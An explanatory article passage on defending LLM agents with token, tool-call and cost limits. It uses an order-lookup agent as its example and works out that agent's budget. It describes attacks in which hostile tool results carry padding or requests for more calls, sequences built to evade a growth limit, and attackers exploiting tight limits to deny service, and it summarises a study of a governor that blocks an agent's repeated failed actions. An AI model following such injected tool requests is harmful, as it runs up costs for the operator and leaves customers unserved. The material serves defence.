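Zhang, Xia and colleagues use simpler rules, which the agent's software checks before each model call. The rules limit the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. They come in loose, medium and strict versions, and the medium version stops a session once its cost reaches $0.10. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each version, and every version stopped all of them. Replays cannot show how an attacker would adapt, but the researchers also built several sequences to avoid the growth limit, and the other limits stopped those.

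These attacks also contained no format errors. Their tool results matched the schema but carried padding or requests for more calls. The growth limit usually reacted first, but it would miss a loop of short malformed calls. In the medium version, it ignores increases of 2,000 tokens or less, and each failure in the shop's earlier example adds only 600. The cost limit would eventually stop that loop. At uncached GPT-6.2 Sol prices, six attempts cost $0.114, so the software would block the seventh.

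The medium limits also stopped legitimate work. The limit of five tool calls in a row interrupted all 60 test tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. In another test, agents with a fixed $0.10 limit finished 13 of 24 tasks. Nine of the others stopped after nine of ten milestones, so in that position the shop would have paid for most of the work and received nothing. Agents whose limit could rise to $0.13 or $0.16 as they completed confirmed milestones finished 22 of 24. Because they could spend more, the test does not show whether tying the increase to progress made any difference.

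Teams cannot assume that someone else has set such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public projects for MCP servers and connections. Seventeen had at least one of the four safeguards, and only one limited cost. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python library, who replied that the application using the library was responsible.

### When the limit becomes the attack

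A tight limit lets an attacker easily stop the agent, as in El Mir and colleagues' game, where two bad replies were enough to discard a round. This is a serious objection because leaving a customer unanswered may cost the shop more than the retries would have.

Suppose a failed lookup goes to a staff member at a cost of $3. The third attempt at a short call costs about 2 cents, so it is worth making even with a 1 percent chance of success. The cost of one customer's retries therefore rarely justifies a strict limit. The reasons to stop retrying are evidence that the cause of the failure will persist and the total cost if an attacker opens thousands of conversations. Sending all of those conversations to staff would cost far more than the model calls, so the first fallback should be something cheap, such as a link to an ordinary order-status page.

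Blocking can also waste the calls it is meant to save. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Ziegler (2026) studied a governor, a supervising program that stops an agent from repeating failed actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a file after receiving a wrong hint about its location. Each time the governor became stricter, the experiment could make a tool call fail, and at the highest setting, the first increase in strictness always caused a failure. The governor then treated the correct action as a failure and blocked it. The model kept proposing actions that the governor rejected, an average of 7.6 times per run, and succeeded in only 16 of 48 runs.

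Ziegler then made the governor intervene less often after failures it had caused. The governor kept a moving average of these failures, which rose to 0.3 after the first one. At the medium setting, the chance of intervention at the next step was then 1 − 3 × 0.3, or 10 percent. The average fell as tools ran normally, so the governor gradually intervened more often. The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.75 (36 of 48 runs), and blocked proposals fell to 0.3 per run.

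The improvement may be hard to reproduce outside the experiment, because Ziegler caused the failures deliberately and told the governor which ones they were, which a real agent would have to work out itself. The study also used only six tasks, and on one of them the number of successful runs fell from eight out of eight to five. It still supports two precautions. A record of failure should expire, since the fault may have been temporary, and a limit should end the run or start a fallback instead of letting the model propose blocked actions.

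Several choices reduce what an attacker gains by triggering a limit:

- **Limit each account before the whole service.** If the only cap is a daily total, one attacker can use it up and shut out every customer.
- **Remove the suspect input and try once more.** If a supplier's page seems to cause the failures, the agent may be able to finish without it.
- **Keep confirmed results.** A customer who asked about three parcels should still receive the two answers the agent found.
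- **Never make a consequential action, such as a refund, the default after repeated failures.**

These measures cannot keep a task running if it depends on a tool that an attacker controls. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, false timeouts prevented many tasks from finishing with or without the budget.

### A budget for the order-lookup agent

The shop can set its own limit from normal traces. Suppose it reviews 1,000 successful runs. The first call in each run reads 6,000 tokens, every later call reads 600 more than the one before, and each call writes 400 tokens. The shop also caps each output at 2,000 tokens.

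| Model calls in the run | Number of runs | Tokens used | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 880 | 13,400 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 105 | 21,000 | 22,600 |
| 4 | 12 | 29,200 | 30,800 |
| 5 | 3 | 38,000 | 39,600 |

The last column follows Chen and colleagues' method of reserving the most tokens the next call could use. In a two-call run, the first call uses 6,400 tokens. The second reads 6,600 and could write up to 2,000, so the run needs a budget of 15,000 even though it normally uses less.

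A budget of 22,600 tokens would have interrupted 15 of these 1,000 customers, and one of 30,800 would have interrupted three. The shop chooses 30,800. The model calls for one question can then cost at most about 12 cents at uncached GPT-6.2 Sol prices, no matter how the outputs fail. The four long outputs in the earlier example cost 90 cents. Ten thousand hostile conversations could still cost about $1,200, so the shop also needs a limit for each account.

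Within the 30,800 tokens, the shop allows two recovery calls per question, shared by all layers. The 10 percent recovery pool from *Bounded Autonomy* would be too small here, because a single call uses more than 3,080 tokens. If the model writes `order_number` twice in a row, the rule against repeated errors stops the run after 13,400 tokens, costing about 3 cents, and the customer receives a link to the order-status page.

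The three longest runs probably came from customers with several parcels. To serve these customers, the software can add enough tokens for one more call each time the tool returns the status of another order on the customer's account. It adds no tokens for a malformed output or a tool message requesting another attempt.

As with an alarm's baseline, the shop should check the sample for hidden attacks and recalculate the budget whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a schema.
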